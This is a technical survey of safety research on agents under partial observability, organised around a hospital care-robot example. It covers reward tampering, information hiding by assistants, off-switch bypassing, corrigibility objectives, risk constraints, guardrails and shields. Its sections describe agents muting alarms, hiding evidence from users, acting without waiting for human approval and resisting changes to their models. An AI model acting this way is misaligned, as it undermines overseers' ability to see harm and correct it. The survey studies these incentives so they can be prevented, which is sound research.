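Hibbard argues from examples, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) replies that some utility functions defined on states directly favour self-delusion. A designer who mistakenly matched "patient in comfort" to "alarm silent" would create such a function. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the agent's model must be accurate but argues that agents with inaccurate models would fail in much simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This argument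 is less reassuring when the harm is hidden, because a robot that underestimates silent pain could keep doing so for years without anyone noticing.

### Tampering with the input to the reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for general conditions under which an agent has no reason to tamper. They draw the decision problem as a causal influence diagram, whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If there is such a path, the incentive is possible but not certain.

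For the care robot, the path runs from its decision to the condition of the alarm, then to the reading and the reward. Everitt and colleagues write an observation as

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ contains the facts that matter for the task and Θₜ describes how these facts produce observations. Reward-input tampering means pushing Θₜ outside the range the designer intended. Turning a camera stays within this range, but taping a picture over the lens does not. The paper treats tampering with the program that computes the reward as a separate problem.

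Giving a robot a better sensor can strengthen its incentive to tamper with the alarm that its reward depends on. If the robot also relies on the alarm for information, disabling it deprives the robot of that information, but a robot with its own pain sensor loses no information by disabling the alarm.

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, the designer could give reward only while the agent follows it, but then it would be easier to program that policy directly. A more practical version might withhold all reward once the robot touches the alarm. This would cover only the kinds of tampering the designer thought of.

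The other remedy, the belief-based reward, depends on what the agent's beliefs mean. The program that computes the reward receives those beliefs as numbers, and further training can change what the numbers mean. Numbers that used to mean 90% confidence that someone is comfortable might come to mean 90% confidence that they are in pain. An agent that foresaw this might refuse to learn in order to keep its predictive model from changing. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent plan as if its present model would always choose its actions. They show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its future models.

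This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The model would not be private if nurses read the robot's beliefs on a screen and acted on them. Solving the tampering problem also requires a reward program that interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could seek out beliefs that the program interprets incorrectly.

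Finally, observations must sometimes reveal the state that matters. Representing pain that never affects any observation does not help a model predict observations, so training it to predict them does not protect patients who suffer without any sign. Removing the incentive to tamper also does not ensure that the designer chose the right reward, a problem the paper leaves open.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goal

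An AI assistant may interfere with evidence even when it has the same reward as its user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies assistance games, in which a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows. In the partially observable version, each has separate observations and can influence what the other observes.

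An assistant that shares the user's reward can have an incentive to be more open. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and has a 50% chance of success. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user should not run the experiment, so the value is 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only after a success, so the average value is 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its errors.

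Emmons and colleagues define an action as observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. They identify three reasons why an optimal assistant might interfere.

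The assistant may have private information. In the paper's example, the user must choose from a list of ten CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software. If it cannot tell the user, it should hide the incompatible versions. The assistant would not need to interfere with what the user observes if it had no private information, or if it could send unlimited messages that the user understood.

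The same can happen on the ward if a nurse who hears only the alarm decides whether the robot lifts, and the robot senses pain perfectly but cannot communicate. The nurse approves lifts when the alarm is silent, which gives a value of 0.41 per visit. If the robot mutes the alarm whenever the patient is comfortable, it prevents false alarms and the value rises to 0.50. Each muting counts as interference because a muted alarm carries no information. But a nurse who knows the robot's policy learns more than before, because the alarm now sounds in 80% of cases of pain and never when the patient is comfortable.

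Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, which accounts for what the human can infer from the assistant's policy if they know it. They prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at this level. This holds because the assistant can always switch to a more informative policy, and the human can add the noise back if it was useful. The theorem does not show that training would find such a pair, or that a real user would know the assistant's policy. A nurse who did not know the policy could not tell whether a robot was muting false alarms or real ones.

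The assistant may also interfere with what the user observes to learn what the user prefers. For example, a user chooses between two computers, both optimized for ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it were optimized for graphics processors and watches which one the user picks, because it will have to make that choice for the user later. The user could avoid this by using the choice between the two computers as a code for their preference, but few people would. Similarly, a care robot might fake an alarm to see how a nurse weighs pain relief against sleep. The incentive disappears if the assistant and the user can both send messages, but not if only the assistant can, because the user has the missing information.

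Human error can also give an AI system a reason to limit what a user observes. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better option, which has an expected value of 4. A user who chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gets an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, the user makes more mistakes when the difference is 1, and this outweighs making fewer when it is 7.

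The paper also simulates a user who chooses among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees one number for each product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide products from the user. If the user chooses almost at random and the assistant has seen two numbers, the assistant does best to hide four products, which leaves the user no choice. This raises the expected value from about 1.0 to 1.2. With a more rational user, hiding products also loses the benefit of what the user knows, so the assistant should hide fewer. An assistant with no private information should hide none. The simulation considers only assistants that always hide a fixed number of products.

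### When waiting for the human is not optimal

An agent could leave the evidence alone but prevent the human from acting on it. In the original off-switch game, an AI can act, shut itself down, or wait and let a human decide. An AI that is uncertain about a rational human's preferences always has a reason to wait if the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this last assumption but still gives the AI and the human the same payoff.

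In their File Deletion Game, an assistant has written code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is for the old or new version. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it gives these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
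| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should approve. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. The optimal policy is to run legacy code immediately and wait only with modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. The assistant then bypasses the user when the code is legacy, even though both are rational and have the same payoff. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had written, always waiting would earn them (3 + 5)/4, or 2.

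Giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always wait. The user then approves only with version 2.0, for a payoff of 1. If the user sees the full version number, always waiting gives 7/6, but the pair can do better if the assistant runs type A immediately and waits with type B, which the user refuses only on version 1.0. This avoids only the −5 outcome and raises the payoff to 8/6. The extra information makes possible a better combination of decisions that requires less waiting. In other games, more information leads to more waiting. Giving the assistant a limited way to send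 messages can also make it wait less.

An assistant can always wait without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. The care robot would never need to wait if it could sense pain perfectly and also hear the alarm. Acting alone, it would then earn 0.90 per visit, compared with 0.41 if it always waited for a nurse who heard only the alarm. If it could report what it sensed, it could wait every time and still earn 0.90.

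Garber and colleagues caution that the shared payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so a policy that maximizes it may still be undesirable. Their game also has only one round, and they assume that asking the human carries no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) develops a related model in which the human privately knows the reward and the AI privately knows how good its own observations are. The model leaves out changes in the physical state so that the immediate value of a correction is easier to separate from the value of the information it provides.

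### Ranking deference above the task

A designer could accept a lower payoff so that the assistant always waits. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate objectives: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

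in which the weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot compensate for failing to defer. Waiting gives U₁ a value of +1, and acting without approval gives it −1, so acting loses 2α₁. If the task payoff lies between −B and B, one of the conditions on the weights is

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The right-hand side is the most the agent could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task together. Nayebi proves that under this and two similar conditions, the optimal assistant in a single round always waits, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages, whatever each side observes. In the File Deletion Game, such an assistant would earn 1 if it sent no message and 2 if it reported the type of code.

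The paper also gives a bound for an agent that has learned the objectives imperfectly:

P(failure) ≤ (ε_control + 4ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Failure means acting or shutting down without approval, lying, or having more impact than the fourth objective allows. ε_control measures how far the agent's planning falls short of optimal, ε_model is the error in its learned objectives, and the Δs are the safety margins the weights provide. If both errors are 0.01 and each margin is 10, the probability of failure is at most 1.5%. The paper's abstract mentions mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history, which is much harder to guarantee.

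The theorem for several rounds requires each margin to exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)γ/(1 − γ). Because Δ₃ is always less than α₄, the smallest of the four safety weights, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9. A reward two steps ahead would then count for little more than 1% of its value. The theorem also guarantees a net benefit to the human only if there is no error at all, because it requires the worst expected task payoff to be at least B, the highest payoff possible.

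Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate these requirements. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

An agent that always waits can still do harm if the human approves harmful actions. Even in a single round, the guarantee of net benefit assumes that the human shuts the agent down whenever the expected task payoff is negative, given what the human knows. A nurse who hears only the alarm could follow this rule perfectly and still approve lifts that hurt patients without setting off the alarm, if the robot did not report the pain it sensed. The truthfulness objective does not prevent this, because the robot can satisfy it by sending no messages. The robot has a reason to report the pain only if the designer has included pain in the task objective.

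## What safety guarantees cover when harm is hidden

Unlike a guarantee that an assistant waits for approval, a guarantee that limits harm covers something that the robot and the nurse may both be unable to observe. Any proof of such a guarantee therefore assumes some link between the hidden harm and the observations, and the guarantee may not hold if that assumption is wrong.

### Limiting the average, the risk or the possibility of harm

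A constrained POMDP has the same kind of cost limit as a constrained MDP, but the agent cannot see the state. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines a constrained POMDP's limit as a bound on the expected total cost, calculated from the agent's initial belief. The policy therefore only has to meet the limit on average over the states that this belief allows.

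Two robots can cause the same average harm but differ greatly in how likely they are to hurt anyone. Suppose each hurt patient adds 1 to the cost, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.1 per shift. A robot that hurts one patient in 10% of shifts meets this limit, and so does a robot that hurts ten patients in 1% of shifts. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out that a limit on expected cost does not strictly bound the probability of a violation. When the cost simply counts hurt patients, the probability of hurting anyone is no higher than the expected cost. That no longer holds if the cost is discounted, because an injury late in the shift then adds little to it.

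A chance constraint limits the probability directly. The designer lists the failures, such as lifting a patient in pain, and sets a limit Δ:

Pr(a failure occurs at any step) ≤ Δ

*ConstrainedZero* (2024) plans in POMDPs under a limit on risk, which it computes from the agent's belief. The limit needs to cover the whole plan. If each lift carries an independent 1% risk of hurting a patient, a robot that makes 100 lifts has a 63% chance of hurting at least one.

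The strictest requirement is that harm has probability zero. Under this requirement, the agent only needs to track which states are possible, not how likely each one is. After each action, it lists every state that could follow from those on its previous list, then deletes any that could not have produced the new observation. The exact probabilities in the model don't matter, which is why *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) describes such probability-one analysis as robust to errors in the transition probabilities.

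This requirement is very demanding if the care robot's alarm ever misses pain. Whether the alarm misses 20% of cases or one in a million, a silent alarm doesn't rule out pain, so the robot is never allowed to lift. If the alarm never misses pain, a single silence is enough to permit lifting, however many patients are in pain. The guarantee is then very fragile, because a designer who wrote 0% for the miss rate when it was really 20% would get a proof of perfect safety for a robot that hurts 2 patients in every 100 visits.

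Engineers can enforce these limits while a robot is running, for example with a shield that blocks unsafe actions or a belief barrier function that keeps the robot's belief within a safe region.

### A 1% limit for the care robot

Suppose the hospital allows the robot to lift only when the risk that the patient is in pain is at most 1%. One silent reading leaves a risk of 2.4%, so the robot may not lift. It can take a second reading, and if the two readings err independently, the alarm misses a patient in pain twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The belief in pain after two silences is

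0.1 × 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.81) = 0.5%

and the robot may lift. But if the alarm misses the same patients both times, the 0.04 in this formula should be 0.2. The true risk is then 2.7%.

| | One silent reading | Two, independent misses | Two, same patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with only silent readings | 83% | 73% | 75% |
| Risk calculated by the robot | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
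| True risk | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Patients hurt per 100 visits if it lifts | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| True value per visit | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

In the last column, the second reading detects no additional pain, but its false alarms stop the robot from lifting some comfortable patients. The remaining silent patients are therefore slightly more likely to be in pain than before, although the risk stated in the robot's certificate has fallen by more than three quarters.

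The certificate still holds if the two readings' errors are somewhat correlated. The risk stays below 1% as long as the second reading misses no more than about 37% of the patients in pain whom the first one missed. In the robot's model, this rate is 20%. To check that figure, someone would have to find patients whose pain the alarm had missed and test the alarm on them again.

### What a program can check

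Solving the problem for a single visit takes only a few multiplications. It becomes much harder when the robot acts many times and each action affects what happens next.

In some problems, a robot receives no observations and must choose a sequence of actions, of any length, and then stop. No program can determine, for every such problem, whether some sequence leaves the patient comfortable with at least a given probability. Approximation is also impossible in general. Even if the best sequence is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of either at least 99% or at most 1%, no program can always tell which. Chatterjee and colleagues cite these results for probabilistic automata, which are POMDPs with only one possible observation, so they also apply to POMDPs in general.

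Questions about probability one are easier. Deciding whether some policy can avoid a set of bad states forever with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, so a program can always find the answer, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose instead that the robot may do harm at first and only has to stop eventually. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this question is undecidable if the robot may have unlimited memory, and they prove that it is EXPTIME-complete if its memory must be finite. Keeping a list of the possible states is no longer enough. Their upper bound on the memory needed is 2^(6n) settings for n states, or about 10¹⁸ for ten states.

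These results rule out a general verifier that could take any POMDP and any acceptable level of risk and always return the right answer, but a proof may still be possible for a particular robot or a fixed number of steps. Some classes of problems are also easier. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies problems in which the agent sometimes learns the exact state, and shows that a program can calculate in exponential time how likely the agent is to reach a target belief. A hospital ward might fit this description if nurses regularly find out exactly how each patient feels, but it would not if some patients can never communicate their pain.

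### Learning to stay within a limit

All of these calculations assume a known model. An agent that has to learn from experience needs enough data to estimate both the reward and the cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bounds on both reward and cost for a constrained POMDP after a finite amount of training.

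Their agent remembers only its last l actions and l + 1 observations, and treats this window as if it were the state. This changes the calculated total reward or cost of any policy by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

Here κ measures how fast old information stops mattering. If two agents start with different beliefs and then take the same action and see the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction κ. The designer can compensate for the error by lowering the cost limit by δ(l), so that any policy that meets the lower limit in the window model also meets the original limit in the real problem.

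With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.5 and a window of 15 actions, the error is at most 0.61, compared with a highest possible total cost of 100. But even with only two possible actions and two possible observations, there are about 2 billion windows of that length, and the algorithm has to store a rule for each one.

The assumption about κ is a problem for lasting conditions. If a patient never groans, a month-old note recording this is still as useful as when it was written, and a short window of silent readings can't replace it. Zaccaria and colleagues mention that the assumption holds when states change quickly enough relative to how much the observations reveal.

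The guarantee also applies only to the average over all the policies that the agent tries during training. A very cautious policy can offset a harmful one, so the final policy may break the limit. More importantly for hidden harm, the guarantee requires the agent to receive the true cost at every step. The agent does not know the state when it acts, but it must learn afterwards whether the patient was hurt, and the care robot's designer has no signal that provides this information.

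### The most cautious plausible theory

A designer who doesn't know whether the alarm's errors are independent could allow for both possibilities. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that evaluates each action under many theories of the world and blocks it if it is too dangerous under any sufficiently plausible theory.

The guardrail gives each theory τ a prior probability P(τ) and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior probability given the data D. Suppose the care robot gives a prior of 90% to the theory that misses are independent and 10% to the theory that the alarm always misses the same patients. After two silences these probabilities have hardly changed. The average risk of pain across the theories is about 0.8% and the highest risk under either theory is 2.7%, so a guardrail that used the average would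 allow the lift, while one that used the maximum would block it.

Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and take the maximum over only the most probable ones. They keep a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Including every conceivable theory would block nearly every action, because some theory always predicts disaster. Unlike the minimax treatment of unseen rewards, their method drops a theory once the data have made it improbable enough.

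The proof has to show that the true theory, τ*, stays in the set. If the data come from τ*, the inverse of its posterior probability does not increase on average. The chance that this inverse ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than δ · P(τ*), the true theory then always remains in the set, and

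P(harm | τ*, D, x) ≤ max P(harm | τ, D, x)

where the maximum is over the theories in the set and x describes the situation and the proposed action. This holds at all times and for all actions at once.

The care robot's designer might choose δ = 5%. If the true theory has a prior of 10%, α has to be below 0.5%. With 1,000 equally likely theories, α has to be below 0.005%, so the guardrail has to consider many more improbable theories. The designer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true or what prior it received. A 5% chance that the bound fails is large compared with a 1% limit on harm, so a hospital would probably want a much smaller δ, which requires an even smaller α.

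A separate theorem covers data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. It shows that, after enough data, the guardrail can use the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, but it does not specify how much data is enough. It also assumes that no two theories predict the same observations, which excludes theories that differ only in how much hidden harm they predict. The bound that uses α allows such theories, but the data can never change their relative probabilities. If one of them predicts that silent patients suffer, the guardrail may have to keep acting on that prediction no matter how much data it collects.

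Both results require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. If the true theory is missing and the samples are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations. Those theories may still be badly wrong about harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. Harm meant a reward above a certain level, which ended the episode. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely came to harm but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often came to harm. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often allowed harm when it accepted a risk of 10% per action, since 25 such actions would cause harm 93% of the time.

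The paper also considers a theory in which "harm" means recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, this theory predicts the same data as the true one, and both can stay in the set. When the records first become incorrect, the data favour the recorded-harm theory. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can try to prevent the first case of tampering. But this doesn't help if the records were incomplete from the start, as they are for patients who suffer silently.

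*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar Bayesian posterior the core of a proposed "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world and answer questions about it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a related proposal, in which a guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by a set amount compared with saying nothing. This comparison prevents the guardrail from blocking a prediction just because harm is likely anyway. People still have to say what counts as harm, but they can do this in ordinary language, and the posterior can cover several interpretations of their words.

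### Asking a mentor

An agent could also ask someone who knows what is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives an input xₜ at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and can learn only from what the mentor does, so the setting suits problems where harm is hidden.

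In general, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The paper proves this by dividing the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. It must then guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, if the payoffs change as fast as the paper's example allows. But the agent makes so many wrong guesses that its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

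Plaut and colleagues then prove that asking for help can work under two conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. What the mentor does for one input must also be nearly as safe for similar inputs:

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here πᵐ is the mentor's policy, and L limits how quickly safety can change. The agent learns the mentor's policy by occasionally asking the mentor questions. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action the agent is considering. As the number of steps grows, both the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

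They may do so very slowly. If n numbers describe each input, regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T steps, and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second formula gives about 100,000 questions for a million steps when n = 1. When n = 10, it gives about 720,000, so the agent would still be asking questions most of the time.

In the same model, an agent that avoids catastrophe gets no reward for also being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which some mistakes are permanent and the agent also has to earn reward. The paper proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less often. This result goes further than Kosoy's suggestion of an advisor who knows where the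 traps are, because it allows infinitely many states. But it assumes that the agent observes the whole state and can measure perfectly how unfamiliar that state is.

The value of these theorems depends on what the mentor can see. A nurse who hears only the alarm would lift every patient whose alarm is silent, and a robot that copied the nurse would have no regret. Each of these lifts would still have a 2.4% chance of hurting the patient, so the chance of completing 100 without hurting anyone is only about 9%.

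A nurse who examined each patient would do better, but the theorem might not apply because it assumes that the mentor's action depends only on input the agent also receives. The nurse would lift one silent patient and leave another in bed, although the robot's readings were identical and the distance between the two inputs was therefore zero. Copying the nurse's action from one patient to the other could be dangerous. The mentor therefore has to recognize the harm, and the robot has to see whatever distinguishes harmful cases from safe ones.

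*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) does not assume that the agent observes the full state. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L, a very large loss, is also possible. Because it has always done well, trying anything new offers it little gain and risks a large loss. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times, so that it can learn.

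They prove that the agent will never be the first to cause an event E, as long as

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant. Until a mentor causes the event, the agent will not. Each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L, and the bound on how often the agent has to hand over control for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent also avoids new actions that would be beneficial, and no computer could run it exactly.

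The main restriction for hidden harm is that the program must detect the event from the recorded history of actions, observations and rewards. It can detect "lifting after an alarm" but not "lifting a silent patient who is in pain", because the history would be the same if the patient were comfortable. The closest event it can detect is "lifting after silence", and once a nurse has lifted a patient after silence, this guarantee no longer stops the robot from doing the same.

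### Harm outside the proof

A safety proof covers only the harms in its model. If the model has states for pain and comfort but not for fear, a robot could meet the 1% limit on pain while still frightening every patient it lifts. More alarm readings would not reveal the omission. A cautious Bayesian guardrail would help only if at least one of its theories counted fear as harm.

A model can also include harm that doesn't affect the observations. For example, suppose 8% of patients on a ward are in pain, the alarm catches all of them, and false alarms occur in 9.8% of readings from comfortable patients. Pairs of readings from this ward would show the same pattern as pairs from the ward where 10% are in pain and the alarm always misses the same fifth of them. Among patients with no alarm in either reading, none are in pain on the first ward, but 2.7% are on the second. Any certificate based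 only on such pairs must give the same answer for both wards, so to be safe on both, it would have to rule out lifting on both.

More readings per patient might eventually distinguish the two wards, because patients who suffer silently never set off false alarms, while comfortable patients sometimes do. If both groups set off false alarms equally often, no number of readings would help, and neither would better learning. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that when different hidden states call for different actions, a more accurate representation of the same observations cannot remove the resulting loss.

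The hospital needs evidence independent of the alarm. If nurses examined 299 randomly chosen patients who had been silent twice and found none in pain, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such patients were in pain. This assumes that the examination detects all pain. The certificate would also be wrong about any patients whose pain the nurses missed.

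## Experiments in simulated environments

In a simulation, the program stores the hidden state and can count every harm, including harms the agent never detected. A hospital that wants to know how often its robot hurts silent patients has to send nurses to examine them. But the simulation's designer also writes the rules that link the hidden state to the observations. The experiment can show how well a method works when the agent's model matches those rules, or when the designer deliberately makes the two differ, but not how often a real alarm misses real pain or whether the designer forgot a kind of harm.

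In the experiments below, none of which simulates pain, the hidden facts are mostly positions and intentions, such as where the robot is, whether someone is standing behind a bus, or where a pedestrian is heading.

### Blocking actions that might be unsafe

Carr and colleagues build shields, which block unsafe actions, for learning agents that cannot see the full state. Each shield relies on a list of the states the agent could be in, without their probabilities. The designer specifies which states to avoid and usually which to reach. A list is safe if some policy that starts from it never enters a forbidden state and reaches a target with probability one. A program computes the safe lists before training, and the shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to another safe list.

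Suppose the care robot could examine patients, and the examination always detected pain when it was present. If the alarm stays silent, both "in pain" and "comfortable" remain on the list of possible states, so the shield blocks lifting but allows the examination. If the examination shows that the patient is comfortable, only that state remains, and the shield allows the lift. Something similar happens in one of the paper's test problems, where an agent with a short range of vision has to evade a faster robot. At one point the shield blocks two directions of movement, and the agent scans the whole grid, which shortens the list.

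The targets matter because a shield that only avoids forbidden states can end up blocking every action. A shield with targets also keeps the agent out of dead ends, but it cannot make the agent head for a target. The agent is certain to reach one eventually if it keeps trying every allowed action, but there is no limit on how many steps this may take.

The designer does not need to know transition probabilities or rewards, but does need to know which observations each state can produce. The model must include every possible transition. It may also include impossible ones if the shield only avoids harm, but not if the shield has targets.

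Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid-based problems, the largest of which had at least 4,232 states. They computed each shield within a few minutes. The table gives results for REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode could contain at most one violation.

| | Violations during training | Violations after training |
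|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Agents entered a forbidden state in 63% of training episodes without a shield and in none with one. The zero rate follows from the theorem, because the shield's model had the same possible transitions as the simulator.

The last two rows show whether an agent can learn to act safely without its shield. In both cases, the agent trained with a full shield for 1,000 episodes. An agent that has always had a shield has never received the penalties that the shield prevents, so it has not learned which actions to avoid. Phasing the shield out, by applying it with decreasing probability, let the agent learn this from 27 violations. That may be acceptable for a simulated rover, but on a hospital ward each violation would injure a patient.

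Shields also sped up learning. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random hit a trap after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. The shielded agent found the reward much more often, so it had more to learn from. In another problem, an agent without a shield learned to avoid patrolling robots by staying in a corner. Its return was −100, and the best possible return was 991.

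Two alternatives worked less well. Telling the agent which states were possible, without blocking any actions, helped it learn faster but did not prevent violations. Adding rewards for progress towards the goal also sped up early learning but seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks.

The shield had little effect on performance in the problem with the faster robot. It ignores probabilities, so it blocked some actions that very rarely led to collisions when agents without a shield took them.

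### Building a shield from smaller ones

The number of possible sets of states that an agent might be in doubles with each additional state. A grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces this number by dividing the problem into parts and computing a separate shield for each.

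In one example, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with five zones that it cannot leave once it enters. Each move takes it one cell, or two if it slips. The method divides the grid into four quadrants. Each quadrant's model also includes the neighbouring cells that the agent could reach in one move, and treats them as places where the agent stops. A quadrant and its neighbouring cells total at most 32 cells, which gives about 4.3 billion possible sets of positions. The four quadrants together have about a billionth as many sets as the full grid. When the agent crosses a border, one quadrant's shield passes the list of possible positions to the next.

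The parts can also be tasks instead of places. For example, a designer could separate saving fuel from avoiding collisions. According to the paper, this approach kept agents safe in environments 100 times larger than other model-based methods could handle. It reduces the computation required but not the knowledge, since someone still has to list the possible transitions in every part.

### Sampling the states a robot might be in

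A robot with noisy sensors can seldom rule out every dangerous state, so a shield that allows only actions certain to be safe may never let it move. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, limit the probability of harm instead. Their robot does not know its own position, so it represents its belief as thousands of particles, each a possible position. Between measurements, it moves every particle according to a model of its own motion. After each measurement, it replaces improbable particles with copies of more probable ones.

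The safety filter uses a belief control barrier function. When the robot's position is known, a barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach an unsafe region, and the limit tightens as it gets closer. Applying this rule to every particle could leave the robot unable to move, so the filter ignores the particles in the most danger. A statistical method called conformal prediction determines how many it can ignore.

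Suppose we draw N numbers at random from the same distribution and sort them from smallest to largest. If we then draw one more, the probability that it is no larger than the r-th number is at least 1 − δ, provided that

r = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This holds for any distribution, because the new number is equally likely to take any place in the order. In the filter, each number measures how close a particle has come to the unsafe region since the last measurement, with larger numbers for closer approaches. The robot's true path counts as the extra draw. With 8,000 particles and δ = 1%, r is 7,921. The filter therefore has to keep 7,921 particles safe and can ignore the other 79. It makes the smallest change to the planned movement that achieves this.

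This covers the interval until the next measurement. Over M intervals, the probability of staying safe throughout is at least

(1 − δ)ᴹ

One of the tests used δ = 1% and five measurements a second, so this bound falls to about 61% after ten seconds. A bound of 99% over the same period would require a δ of about 0.02%. The filter would then need nearly 5,000 particles and have to keep all of them safe.

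The proof assumes that the particles are independent draws from the correct belief, which is only approximately true. It also assumes that the filter can always find a suitable movement and that a new measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe.

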